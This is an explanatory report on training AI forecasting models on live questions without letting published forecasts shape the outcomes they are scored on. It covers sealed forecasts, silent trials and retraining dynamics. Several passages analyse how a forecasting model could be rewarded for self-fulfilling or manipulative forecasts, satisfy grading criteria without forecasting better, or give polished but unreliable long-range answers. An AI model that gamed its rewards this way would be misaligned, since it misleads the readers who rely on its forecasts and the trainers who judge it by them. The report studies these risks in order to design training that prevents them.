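Even if the evidence supplied with a question doesn't reveal the answer, a model may have learned it from its original training text. Trainers therefore prefer events from after that text ends, which leaves only a short period to draw questions from. *AlphaBet* started with a model released on 28 July 2025 and used forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026.

A resolved question is usable only if its answer became known after the base model's training text ended. All of OpenForecaster's generated questions resolve by April 2025, before the release of the base model used in *AlphaBet*, so its training text could include any of the answers. The most capable base models are usually the newest, which leave the fewest usable questions. If the hypothetical operator's archive grows by 10,000 questions a month, a base model whose training text ended two months ago would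 leave it only 20,000 usable ones.

To widen the window, Lee and colleagues suggest having the model forecast either older events that it remembers poorly or invented events. The poorly remembered events may be obscure, however, and somebody has to decide how each invented event ends.

The archive also has to contain useful evidence from before the event. Ye and colleagues used saved Reddit posts, so they wanted questions that users had discussed in enough detail. After applying this condition and balancing the answers and topics, they kept 216 of the 3,427 resolved questions.

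### Habits from the archive

Training on past events may teach habits that don't suit live questions. In the system of Afifi and colleagues, attempted searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, partly because the trained model retried less often after an empty or filtered result. Retrying less makes sense when a filter is removing pages. In one test run, the filter rejected an encyclopedia article about talks between the US and Iran because the article mentioned a date one week after the cutoff. On a live question, the page would have been available, and another search might have been worthwhile.

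OpenForecaster's training evidence always stops at least a month before the question's recorded resolution date, so the model gets little training in using news from the final weeks, when readers may want a forecast most.

The model also never learns how people respond to its own forecasts. Past outcomes reflect reactions to opinion polls and market prices, but not to the model's forecasts, which didn't exist yet. In the outbreak example, the model would therefore make the same error as one trained on withheld forecasts.

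All four teams also tested their models on resolved questions, so their results can't show how much these gaps matter in live use.

### Moving to live questions

Han and colleagues believe that FutureWorld is the first openly available system in which models learn from the outcomes of their own live forecasts. They trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days. Each model learned from roughly 2,600 questions, after the system discarded those with no timely answer.

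The original model and all eight daily versions were then tested on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day. The models also did better on a separate benchmark that included multiple-choice and numerical questions.

Some of this improvement may come from looking up other people's forecasts. FutureWorld doesn't stop its models from reading prediction markets, and Han and colleagues say that how this affects what the models learn is an open problem. The effect could be large. Afifi and colleagues found that hiding the market price from the frontier models worsened their Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times any training effect they measured.

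Live training doesn't have to base the reward on the outcome. Han and colleagues describe an earlier live system, UniPat AI's Echo, which scores the forecasting process against a list of criteria. A model can't raise this score by changing the event, but it may learn to satisfy the criteria without forecasting better.

Training on live questions prevents leaks, but the forecaster can't be rewarded until each question resolves. FutureWorld shortens the wait by asking only about the next day. It could recover some of the questions it discards by checking for answers again later, and its separate benchmark already allows an extra day for answers to appear. Training on questions that take a month to resolve would be closer to what most readers want from a forecaster, but if the operator published those forecasts, readers would have a month instead of a day to act on them.

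## Delaying publication until the question resolves

An operator can train on live questions without letting readers affect the outcomes if it publishes each forecast only after its question has resolved. Every forecast can still earn a reward, and readers eventually see all of them, but only once they can also look up the answers.

### Sealing and opening a forecast

Readers who first see a forecast after the event may doubt that the operator made it beforehand. The operator can prove it with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing one digit in the file gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long file from its hash. The operator publishes the hash on the day of the forecast and the file after the question resolves. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and check that it matches.

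In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) delayed publishing their forecasts of when financial bubbles would end. On 2 November 2009 they posted the hashes of three forecasts on a public server for scientific papers, which recorded the date independently. They added a fourth in December and promised to publish all four forecasts on 1 May 2010. They delayed publication partly to avoid problems of "liability, ethics and speculation".

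A hash proves that a forecast hasn't changed, but not that it was the only one. A dishonest operator could seal forecasts of 10% and 90% on the same question and reveal whichever did better. Sornette and colleagues promised to reveal their failed forecasts as well as their successful ones, and every new version of their paper repeated the earlier hashes, so a missing forecast would have been obvious. For a later round, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010) put forecasts for 27 bubbles into one document with one hash, so nobody could verify the good forecasts without seeing the bad ones.

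When Sornette and colleagues revealed the first four forecasts, Brazilian shares and gold had changed course within the predicted periods. A European bond index had changed course just before its forecast. Cotton still seemed to be in a bubble, so that forecast became public before anyone could tell whether it was right. This was acceptable in a test of forecasting skill, but if a training operator revealed its forecasts on a fixed date, readers could still affect the outcomes of the unresolved ones.

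Very short forecasts need another precaution. If the file contains only a whole-number percentage, anyone can hash all 101 possibilities to find the match. *Sealed predictions* describes a public sealing system that adds a random value to the text before hashing it and reveals that value when the forecast opens. The system also encrypts the text until then.

Keeping forecasts secret protects training. Hashing only makes the track record believable, so an operator that didn't care about its public record could skip it.

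### Who must not read the forecast, and for how long

The embargo has to cover everyone who could change the event or the recorded answer. For the regional bank, that includes depositors, journalists, the regulator, whoever resolves the question, and other AI systems that could act on the forecast. As with the lottery, the operator's own employees count as readers, so a program has to score the forecasts.

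The forecast should stay sealed until the recorded answer is final. For example, statistics offices often revise their first estimate of economic growth, so a question about growth has to specify which estimate counts, and the embargo has to last until that estimate is published.

The operator can sometimes publish earlier, if the outcome is settled before the question resolves. September's consumer prices are settled when September ends, but the US government usually publishes the inflation figure around the middle of October. A forecast released on 1 October could help bond traders for two weeks without changing what people paid in September. The bank question has no such gap, because depositors can start a run on the last day.

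Opening a forecast can still influence later questions on the same subject, and an embargo on each question separately doesn't prevent that.

### What the delay costs

If the hypothetical operator seals all 10,000 of its monthly forecasts, it can score all of them. Sealing them doesn't make the questions in each monthly update any older, so the embargo doesn't set training back. But every forecast appears 30 days late, so readers get none of them in time. A lottery that withholds 5% would release 9,500 forecasts in time but leave only 500 to score.

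Readers still get a track record. If 1,000 of the month's forecasts were close to 70%, readers could check whether about 700 of those events happened. With independent events, the standard error would be about 1.4 percentage points, so readers could detect serious overconfidence from a single month of forecasts. If the operator also publishes the model's reasoning, readers can see whether the model was right for good reasons.

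Publishing forecasts after the question resolves helps people judge the forecaster, but it doesn't help them decide what to do about the event, since a flood warning is useless after the flood. The track record also describes forecasts that nobody had read before the outcome, so a model can look well calibrated under an embargo even if publishing its forecasts in advance would make them wrong, as in the outbreak example.

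The downside of delaying publication depends heavily on how long questions take to resolve. The table is for an operator that still opens 10,000 questions a month, with an invented 1% chance each month that any given sealed forecast leaks.

| Time to resolution | Age of questions at each monthly update | Forecasts under seal at any time | Chance that a forecast leaks before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
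| A week | 7 to 37 days | About 2,300 | 0.2% |
| 30 days | 30 to 60 days | 10,000 | 1% |
| A year | 12 to 13 months | 120,000 | 11% |
| Ten years | 120 to 121 months | 1.2 million | 70% |

An embargo of a week seems tolerable for many subjects. During a year-long embargo, most of the decisions that a forecast could have informed will be made without it. With a ten-year question, the embargo would make a city deciding in 2026 whether to build a flood barrier wait until 2036 for the forecast. The operator would also wait until 2036 for its first reward, by which time the model would be obsolete, but it would face that delay even without an embargo because the reward depends on the outcome.

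Long-range questions also give readers the most time to change the outcome, so an operator can't simply drop the embargo for those questions.

### The Federal Reserve's five-year delay

Staff at the US Federal Reserve write economic forecasts for the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates. The committee receives a forecast before each meeting, and the public gets it about five years later, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials*. The forecasts look at most nine quarters ahead, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *ASCII Data Set from the Board of Governors*, so the delay is more than twice as long as needed to keep them private until they resolve.

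The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* allow the committee to delay publication if immediate disclosure would probably let speculators profit unfairly, disturb securities markets or interfere with the committee's objectives. These general grounds don't explain the five-year delay. In an older amendment to the rules, the committee judged that delaying a different document, its domestic policy directive, by 45 days was enough to guard against speculation and harmful market reactions.

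*Improving Fed communications* (Bernanke, 2025) gives another reason for secrecy. Some staff worry that they would be less frank with the committee if the public could soon read their forecasts. They might hesitate, for instance, to show the effects of a large tax change that Congress was still considering. Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, replies that staff could put such cases in separate, private scenarios. He wants the Fed to publish the staff's main forecast every quarter with the interest-rate decision, and notes that almost all other major central banks already publish a forecast. In June 2026, Cecchetti and Schoenholtz still discussed this as a proposal in *Warsh's communications dilemma*.

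The delay still preserves a track record. The Philadelphia Fed's *PDF Data Set from the Board of Governors* contains staff projections from 1966 to 2019, and *Fiscal Forecasts at the FOMC* checked the staff's forecasts of the government's finances for bias and found little. But Bernanke argues that the public loses an explanation of current policy and of how the FOMC might respond if the economy changed unexpectedly.

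The Federal Reserve's practice has a serious flaw as a model for training, because the people with the most power over the outcome read the forecast first. Suppose the staff forecast inflation of 4%, the committee raises interest rates in response, and inflation turns out to be 3%. The forecast has changed its own outcome even though the public has not seen it. An AI forecaster rewarded under the same arrangement would be able to influence the outcomes it predicts through the officials who read its forecasts.

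The committee members' own projections come out without this delay and are sometimes meant to have an influence. Bernanke recalls that in January 2012 the committee began publishing its members' interest-rate projections partly to convince investors that rates would stay low. Investors had kept expecting an early rise, which made borrowing conditions tighter than the committee wanted.

Keeping forecasts secret for years is also difficult. The Federal Reserve's *Program for Security of FOMC Information* (2024) puts staff forecasts in a restricted class, but on 29 June 2015 somebody mistakenly posted three files of them on the public website in a package of computer code. According to Dow Jones Newswires' *Fed Forecasts Leaked 5 Years Early*, nobody at the central bank noticed for about three weeks. The Federal Reserve acknowledged the error on 24 July in *Staff economic projections for the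 June 16-17, 2015, FOMC meeting* (2015) and made the projections easier to find, since they were already public. A training operator would have to discard any leaked forecasts, which it could do only if it discovered the leak.

### Silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals have a closer equivalent called a silent trial, in which a prediction model runs on real patients but the clinicians treating them don't see its predictions. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict whether an infant with a swollen kidney will need surgery. From August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded the predictions while the clinicians treated patients as usual.

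On earlier data, the model had a 90% chance of ranking a kidney that needed surgery above one that didn't. For the hidden predictions in the trial, this fell to 50%, no better than chance. Much of the drop came from a change in the image file format, and after correcting it Kwong and colleagues got the figure back to about 85%. They then retrained the model on the original and trial data combined, and it reached about 91% in a second silent trial.

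The secrecy mattered because the predicted outcome was the clinicians' own decision to operate. If they had seen a high prediction, they might have been more willing to operate, which would have made the prediction correct and biased the records used for retraining.

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a similar trial covering 1,052 admissions to a children's hospital in the first half of 2024. The system predicted each child's length of stay on admission and stored the result where clinicians couldn't see it, partly to avoid changing their decisions. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes a "silent mode" as a regular stage before clinical use at Duke's health-innovation institute.

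Silent trials hide predictions from the people most able to act on them, which the Federal Reserve doesn't do, and Kwong and colleagues show that the resulting data can be used for training. But a silent trial is temporary. Patients lose little while a hospital tests an unproven model, and the hospital can start showing the predictions if the model does well. A forecasting service that retrained every month would have to keep its embargo indefinitely. Silent trials also can't show whether predictions help the people who read them. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* leaves that to a later study in which clinicians see the output.

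### Scoring a forecast against a later forecast

*Recursive forecasting*, Arun's April 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a way to reward long-range forecasts sooner. It addresses models that pursue only rewards that arrive soon after they answer. Such a model might forecast well a month ahead but give polished, unreliable answers about events three months away, because its trainers graded those answers on how convincing they looked.

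Arun's example is a presidential election in November 2032, with three forecasts leading up to it.

1. On 7 August, the model predicts what it will answer on 7 September.
2. On 7 September, it predicts what it will answer on 7 October. The trainers compare this with the August answer, and the difference determines the August reward.
3. On 7 October, it forecasts the election itself, which determines the September reward.
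4. On 7 November, the result determines the October reward.

Suppose the model forecasts a 55% chance that a candidate will win in August, 62% in September and 58% in October, and the candidate wins. The trainers score each of the first two forecasts by its negative squared difference from the next forecast, and the October forecast by its negative squared difference from the outcome. The rewards are −0.0049 for August, −0.0016 for September and −0.1764 for October. The August reward arrives after one month instead of three.

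The best answer is still the honest one, at least in theory. If the September answer is equally likely to be 50% or 70%, the August answer with the best expected reward is 60%. And if the later answers are honest, 60% is also the event's probability on the evidence available in August. The method is close to temporal difference learning, an established form of reinforcement learning that moves an earlier estimate part of the way towards a later one:

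new estimate = old estimate + *α*(next estimate − old estimate).

With *α* = 0.1, an August estimate of 55% followed by 62% in September would move to 55.7%.

The last step is essential because, without a real outcome, the model could get a perfect score for any answer by repeating it. This limits how much the method helps with ten-year questions. Monthly forecasts would produce a reward after the first month, but the first comparison with reality would still come after ten years. Until then, a model that wrongly forecast 80% every month would get perfect scores.

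Biases can also build up along the chain. If the model is two percentage points too optimistic at each step and expects its later answers to be too, the bias could reach six points after three steps. Arun expects training to correct this, since each biased answer produces a visible error at the next step, but reports no experiment. The model must also believe that the trainers will score it this way, and the trainers must keep control of the rewards until the end.

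Arun warns that the method is suitable only when the forecast doesn't substantially affect the answer. A public election forecast could change how people vote, and training could then reward the model for a self-fulfilling prophecy. In another of Arun's examples, several AI companies ask a forecasting system whether their competitors will stay cautious about releasing new models over the next six months. The system predicts that most will speed up. Each company reads this, decides that it can't risk falling behind, and speeds up too. Delaying publication until the six months had passed would prevent this, but it would also make the forecast useless to the companies, which wanted it to help them coordinate.

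Arun adds that the problem may become much harder if the model also acts in the world between forecasts. Restricting it to forecasting would help but make it considerably less useful.

Suppose a model makes a series of forecasts about a November election, and the reward for its August forecast is settled in September. The operator would still have to keep every forecast sealed until November. If the operator published the August forecast in September, readers would have two months to act on it before the election. Their actions could no longer affect the August forecast's reward, but they could raise the reward for the same model's October forecast if it favored the same outcome. Settling rewards early would therefore give the model feedback sooner without shortening the wait for readers.

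## Training one version of the model and publishing another

An embargo protects training by keeping forecasts from readers until it is too late to use them. An operator can avoid this delay by running two versions of its model on the same questions. It publishes forecasts from a frozen checkpoint, which receives no rewards, and trains only the second version, whose forecasts are sealed. Readers then get timely forecasts on questions that are also used for training.

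### How the two versions take turns

Each round has four steps.

1. The operator freezes version A and publishes its forecasts.
2. Version B answers the same questions, and a program seals its forecasts.
3. As the questions resolve, the program scores B's forecasts and the operator updates B. Version A stays as it is.
4. At the end of the round, the operator freezes B and publishes it in place of A. A copy of B carries on training.

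Let *q* be A's published forecast and *p* be B's sealed one. Readers see only *q*, so the event's probability is *f*(*q*), and B's expected Brier score is

(*p* − *f*(*q*))² + *f*(*q*)(1 − *f*(*q*)).

B's forecast appears only in the error, so B gains nothing by trying to make the event more predictable. Its best forecast is *f*(*q*). *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which started the field of that name, calls this kind of expected score the decoupled risk, because one model makes the forecast and another has shaped the outcome.

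Training version B on sealed forecasts doesn't stop version A's published forecasts from influencing the outcomes used to score B. Suppose A publishes a 60% chance that a regional bank will suspend withdrawals, and this starts a run that forces the suspension. B's sealed samples near 60% then score better than its low ones, even though the bank was sound. B therefore learns to predict outcomes that include the effects of A's forecasts. Two versions of one model also tend to agree, so training may reward B for nearly the same forecast that caused the run.

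Promoting B to publication can let it influence the outcomes of questions it has already forecast but that haven't yet resolved. Suppose B makes a sealed forecast in January about a June election and takes over publication in February. Readers of its February forecast could then affect the result used to score its January forecast. To prevent this, the operator would have to drop the January forecast from training or keep B sealed until the election.

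### What successive versions learn

Suppose that each version learns exactly how often events happened while its predecessor was publishing. In the example of the evenly balanced shares, *b* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.6. If the first published version announces a 90% chance of a rise, the shares rise 74% of the time, so the next version announces 74%. The chance then falls to 64.4%, and the third version announces that. Each new version removes 40% of the remaining distance between the forecast and the self-consistent value of 50%. If the operator instead trained the published version on its own score, training would push the 90% forecast up to 100%, and a forecast that began below 50% down to 0%.

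The other sequences in the table follow the same rule.

| Example | Event's probability after a published forecast *q* | Successive published forecasts | Eventual forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 0.5 + 0.6(*q* − 0.5) | 90%, 74%, 64.4%, 58.6%, 55.2% | 50% |
| Outbreak | 0.6 − 0.5*q* | 60%, 30%, 45%, 37.5%, 41.3% | 40% |
| Outbreak with a stronger response | 0.9 − 1.2*q*, but never below 0 | 50%, 30%, 54%, 25.2%, 59.8% | Alternates between 0% and 90% |
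| Readers who make any forecast come true | *q* | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 90% |

In the ordinary outbreak, training one version and publishing another works better than a lottery, which would leave the published forecast at 60%. With separate versions, the training outcomes include the health authority's response, so the forecasts approach the self-consistent 40%.

With the stronger response, each version overshoots by more than the last. Eventually a forecast of 90% prompts measures that prevent the outbreak. The next version, trained on that outcome, forecasts 0%, the authority relaxes its measures, and the chance of an outbreak returns to 90%.

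In general, if the response function's slope at a self-consistent forecast is between −1 and 1, forecasts that start close enough to it will settle on it. If the slope is above 1, they move away from it in one direction. In the newspaper's bank run, 10%, 60% and 90% were all self-consistent. If higher forecasts always make a run more likely, a first version that announced 59% would typically lead later versions down to 10%, and one that announced 61% would lead them up to 90%. A small accident in the first version may therefore decide what happens to the bank, even though nobody has rewarded the model for choosing the outcome.

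Sometimes no stable forecast exists for retraining to settle on. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the event is certain after any forecast below 50% and impossible after any forecast of 50% or higher. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 100% and 0% indefinitely.

Several forecasting services could also make one another's forecasts unstable. If two services each had a response slope of −0.7, either one's forecasts would converge as long as the other's stayed fixed. If both retrained at once, their combined slope would be −1.4, and the forecasts would swing further with each retraining. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe research on groups of competing forecasters, some of which behave chaotically.

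Even a sequence that settles may do so slowly. The hypothetical operator takes a month to open a set of questions, and the last of them resolves 30 days later, so a round lasts about two months. The shares forecast would need eight rounds, or 16 months, to come within a percentage point of 50%. With a more realistic *k* of 0.03, however, the second version's forecast would already be 51.2%. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution to such delays when the data has to come from real use.

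### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimisation, and they call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data its own use produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. For a single yes-no question under the Brier score, a model is performatively stable exactly when its forecast is self-consistent.

Their convergence theorem uses three quantities:

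- *ε* is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters.
- *γ* is the least upward curvature of the loss. It must be above zero, which makes the loss strongly convex and gives it a single lowest point.
- *β* is the most that the slope of the loss can change for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.

If *ε* is less than *γ*/*β*, retraining converges to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. For one forecast under the Brier score, *γ* and *β* are both 2 and *ε* is the steepest slope of the response function. Retraining therefore converges if the slope stays below 1 in absolute value. In the shares example, each round multiplies the distance by 0.6, as predicted.

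Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of these conditions is missing. For instance, if the loss is linear in the parameter, the parameter can alternate between −1 and 1 forever, however weak the model's influence is.

As in the stadium vote, the stable model is generally not the one with the best score. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining can converge in cases where the expected score, plotted against the published forecast, curves the wrong way for direct optimisation. The shares example is one of these cases, which is why retraining and direct optimisation give such different results there.

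The theorem assumes that the operator knows the outcome frequencies exactly. Suppose each version learns from only 100 similar share questions, so that its forecast has a standard error of about five percentage points. When the operator publishes that forecast, part of the error carries over into the next set of outcomes. Over many generations, the typical error grows to 5/√(1 − *k*²), which is 6.3 points for *k* = 0.6 and 16 points for *k* = 0.95, so stronger influence makes retraining noisier even when it converges.

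A language model doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because its loss isn't strongly convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) removes part of this difficulty by assuming that people react to a model's predictions and not to its parameters, which is reasonable for readers of published forecasts. The loss then has to be convex only in the predictions, as the Brier score is. But the procedure in that paper finds the best network in every round, and reinforcement learning only approximates this. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that without any convexity, the available guarantees are for approximately stable models. They also describe "lazy deployment", in which the operator makes many small updates between releases, much as it does here. This too converges under conditions close to those of the original theorem.

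#### Learning from earlier generations too

An operator can also keep the outcomes from earlier versions and train on them. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from several past versions converges for a broader class of problems than ordinary retraining, which uses only the latest version's data. It can also converge faster than any guarantee possible for ordinary retraining, and it converged faster on the paper's benchmarks.

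Old data can help with the stronger outbreak response. If each version learns the average of the last two sets of outcomes, the forecasts run 50%, 30%, 42%, 46.8%, 36.7%, 39.9% and then approach the self-consistent 40.9% instead of swinging between 0% and 90%. The choice of weights matters, though, because the same simple average would slow convergence for the shares. Each generation would eventually remove about 28% of the remaining distance instead of 40%.

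#### Stable forecasts can be uninformative

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always find well-calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if the response function has sudden jumps. The forecaster may need to randomise. In the example where a forecast below 50% makes the event certain, a forecaster could announce 49% or 51% with equal chance. The event would then happen half the time, and the forecasts would look miscalibrated only to a reader who treated 49% and 51% as different predictions.

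Perdomo also shows that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes and even have the worst possible score. In the shares example, the stable forecast of 50% has the worst score and doesn't indicate which weeks the price will rise. Perdomo regards this as a reason to rethink what forecasters should aim for. But an operator that doesn't want its model to move share prices has to accept the poor score to get an honest forecast.

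### Medical scores refitted after they changed treatment

Hospitals and health services have to retrain prediction models whose earlier versions have already affected patients. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses what happens when statisticians ignore this effect. The first version of a risk score estimates a patient's risk under ordinary care. The second version estimates the risk when doctors have seen the first score. That estimate would be right if doctors kept using the first score, but the second score replaces it, so their treatment decisions change.

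Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of an emergency admission, and doctors review the medicines of anyone whose score is above 30%. The review halves the patient's risk, so the next version of the model gives a score of 20%. The doctors then stop reviewing the patient's medicines, and the risk returns to 40%. The version after that gives a score of 40% again, so the patient gets the review only under every second version.

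Liley and colleagues assume that higher scores lead to more treatment and that treatment lowers risk. The response function then slopes downwards, and each type of patient has exactly one self-consistent score. If the slope at that score is −1 or steeper, successive scores end up alternating between two values, unless they start at the self-consistent one. In one of their examples, doctors move resources from patients with scores below 50% to those with scores above it, and the scores settle for some patients but keep oscillating for others.

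A score that does settle predicts the risk that remains after doctors have acted on it. This is useful for planning beds, but it is a poor guide to who needs treatment, because a patient kept well by treatment looks the same as one who was never in danger. Liley and colleagues show by counterexample that such a score does not always prevent as much illness as possible on a limited budget. They also show that fitting the score with a better method can make it less accurate in use, so a hospital might reject an improved model. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add that the bias gets worse as doctors intervene more heavily.

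These results come from mathematics and constructed examples, but the situation they describe is common. Scotland has a national score, called SPARRA, for the risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for almost the whole population, and family doctors can look up their patients' scores and act on them. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, which was built from the records of about 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018. Doctors could see version 3's scores throughout those years, so version 4 learned the risks of a population whose doctors were already using them.

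This also complicates the comparison between the versions. Of the 50,000 people each version ranked as most at risk, about 4,000 more were later admitted to hospital from version 4's list than from version 3's. Version 4 may well be better, but some of the people version 3 flagged may have stayed out of hospital because their doctors acted on the warning, and the comparison counts those people as version 3's mistakes.

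*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same illusion for a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors respond to its warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the warning looks like a false alarm. According to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, retraining on such records may remove the signals that made a model useful.

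Some medical predictions cause the outcomes they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient will probably die, which leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If doctors did this for every patient with a high predicted risk of death, the records would contain no survivors among those patients to correct the model, and each new version would repeat the error, as in the last row of the table.

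Scotland has limited the problem by retraining rarely. It used version 3 of its admissions model from 2013 to 2023 without updating it. In a test by Liley, Bohner and colleagues, a model fitted with a cutoff of May 2014 predicted admissions about as well in 2017 as in 2015. A forecaster of elections and wars would probably go out of date much faster.

### Promoting the version with the best record

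At the end of a round, the operator has to decide whether to promote the new version. Comparing how well different versions scored while their forecasts were being published would reward influence again. With the evenly balanced shares, a version that announces 100% has an expected score of 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 an honest version would get.

The operator's choice between versions can have the same effect as a training reward for influence, even if neither version received one. This is why Bengio and colleagues forbid choosing checkpoints by their record after release, and why the outer loops in Krueger and colleagues' simulations brought back behaviour that ordinary training had avoided.

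Retraining would pull the forecasts back towards 50%, but it might not cancel the selection. Suppose that in every round the operator produces two variants, one five points above the retrained forecast and one five points below. It publishes each on half of the questions, keeps the one with the better score and trains the next pair on that variant's outcomes. If the variant further from 50% always wins, an upward drift stops at 62.5%, where retraining lowers the forecast to 57.5% and selection adds the five points back. At that point, with 5,000 questions for each variant, the more extreme one would win about 95% of the time.

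The operator should therefore compare candidates by their sealed forecasts on the same questions, while another version publishes. If that version announces 50% for the shares, a candidate whose sealed forecast is 100% has an expected score of 0.50, twice as bad as the honest candidate's 0.25. Hospitals can already choose models this way. *DEPLOYR* describes a system that silently ran 12 models for predicting laboratory results. The models' measured ability to separate positive from negative results was generally several percentage points lower than on past records, and *DEPLOYR* recommends basing the final decision to use a model on how it performs when run silently.

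A sealed version earns its record while another version's forecasts are being published, so its score may change once its own forecasts are published. Suppose the published forecast for the outbreak is 60%, which lowers the chance to 30%, and a sealed candidate forecasts 30%. The candidate's expected score is 0.21 and the published version's is 0.30, where lower is better. Once the operator promotes the candidate, its milder warning lets the chance rise to 45%, and its expected score worsens to 0.27. If the operator then returned to the old version because of that score, it would again be choosing between versions by the effects of their published forecasts.

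### What separation costs

The hypothetical operator can publish all 10,000 of its monthly forecasts on time and also score sealed forecasts on the same questions. The main drawback is the extra computing. If both versions do the same amount of work, running them takes twice as much computing as running one. But if training uses four samples per question and the operator previously published one of them, generating a separate forecast to publish raises the number of runs from four to five, an increase of a quarter.

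Both versions could use the same search results, as long as the operator collects them before publishing the forecast. Otherwise the sealed version might find the published forecast and learn to adjust it instead of making its own from scratch. Once the sealed version became the publisher, it would not have that forecast to start from.

Readers also get an older model. Without a safeguard, the operator could publish every monthly update, and the questions used to train each update would be 60 to 90 days old when the next one replaced it. With two-month rounds, they would be 90 to 120 days old when a version was replaced. The sealed version might already have learned about a new government or a change in central bank policy, but readers would have to wait for its promotion. Questions that take longer to resolve lengthen the wait, because the sealed version can't safely take over until its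 own forecasts on those questions have been scored.

The published version still influences the outcomes used for training. To correct for this, the operator would have to estimate the response function, and its own records may not be enough. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that when one model makes every forecast, similar cases always get similar forecasts, so the operator can't tell from the data what a different forecast would have done. The operator could choose at random between two frozen versions for each question and compare the outcomes. If their forecasts differed by ten points and *k* were 0.03, the event's probability would differ by only 0.3 points, and the operator would need almost four years of questions for that difference to reach two standard errors. But influence that weak would do little damage to the training data, because a published forecast that was ten points too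 high would raise the next version's forecast by 0.3 points.

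## Screening out questions that a forecast could influence

Weak influence does little damage to the training data, so the operator could exclude from training only the questions whose outcomes a published forecast might strongly influence. It could still publish forecasts on those questions. With 10,000 new questions a month, it would need to automate the screening by having a language model or a smaller classifier rate every question when it opens.

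### Rating a question

The screen would rate each question on four points:

1. Who will see the forecast before the question resolves, including journalists and other AI systems?
2. Who could change the event, and how many of them would have to act?
3. Would they have enough time, and a reason, to act on the forecast?
4. How few people decide the recorded answer?

The operator has to specify how widely a forecast will be read, because a language model can't tell from a question's wording whether the forecast will go to 200 subscribers or onto the evening news. The forecast's horizon also matters, because most responses take time to organise. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasters who kept to short horizons, over which they expected new public health measures to make little difference. But even a short-horizon forecast could set off a bank run, which can happen in an afternoon.

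The language model would read the question, the source that will settle it, the closing date and a description of the readership. It would rate each point from 0 to 3 and give a reason that a person can check. A program would then combine the ratings. An average would be misleading, because a forecast can't influence anything if one link is missing, however strong the others are. The program should take the lowest rating instead, except that control over either the event or the record is enough:

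risk = min(readership, time and motive, max(control of event, control of record)).

The operator might then drop every question with a risk of 2 or more. It could also train a small classifier on a few thousand questions that people had rated by hand. This would be cheaper, but the classifier would repeat the raters' mistakes.

The decision to screen out a question shouldn't depend on the model's forecast. If only questions with alarming forecasts were dropped, a model could avoid the penalty for a bad forecast by making it alarming. The decision has to be based on how any plausible forecast might affect the outcome.

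The operator also has to screen questions before their outcomes are known. If it dropped questions only after a forecast had visibly caused a bank run, the training data would include too few bank failures, and the model would learn to underestimate how often banks fail.

A question's importance is a poor guide to whether a forecast could influence the outcome. Fybish and Susnjak point out that a hurricane forecast can save lives without changing the hurricane's path. It is therefore safe to ask where the storm will come ashore, but risky to ask whether it will kill more than 50 people, because a frightening forecast may persuade people to leave.

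Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a more lenient test for an AI that picks one answer from a list and shows it to people. A question passes if the best answer is the same whether or not the AI shows people an answer. "Which of these companies' shares will rise most this week?" fails if naming a company is enough to make its shares rise most. The stadium vote passes when the only answers are yes and no, because approval is the more likely result either way. But it is still a bad question for training a model to give probabilities, since announcing 76.7% scores better than an honest 70%.

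### Four questions

Here are some invented ratings for a forecasting service with a large public readership.

| Question | Readership | Control of event | Control of record | Time and motive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a total solar eclipse cross Luxor on 2 August 2027? | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Will US inflation for the month just ended be above 3%? | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Will a phone maker announce a new model by June? | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
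| Will the governing party win a close election in three months? | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Nobody is likely to dispute the eclipse, unless the question is about hotel prices in Luxor.

The inflation figure is safe mainly because the month it measures is over. Control of the record gets a 2 because a small team of statisticians compiles the figure, but they follow fixed procedures and have little reason to care about a forecast. If the question opened a month earlier, raters might disagree, because some would expect businesses that read a forecast of high inflation to raise their prices sooner. The effect on one month's figure would be tiny, but a tenth of a percentage point can change the answer when inflation is close to 3%.

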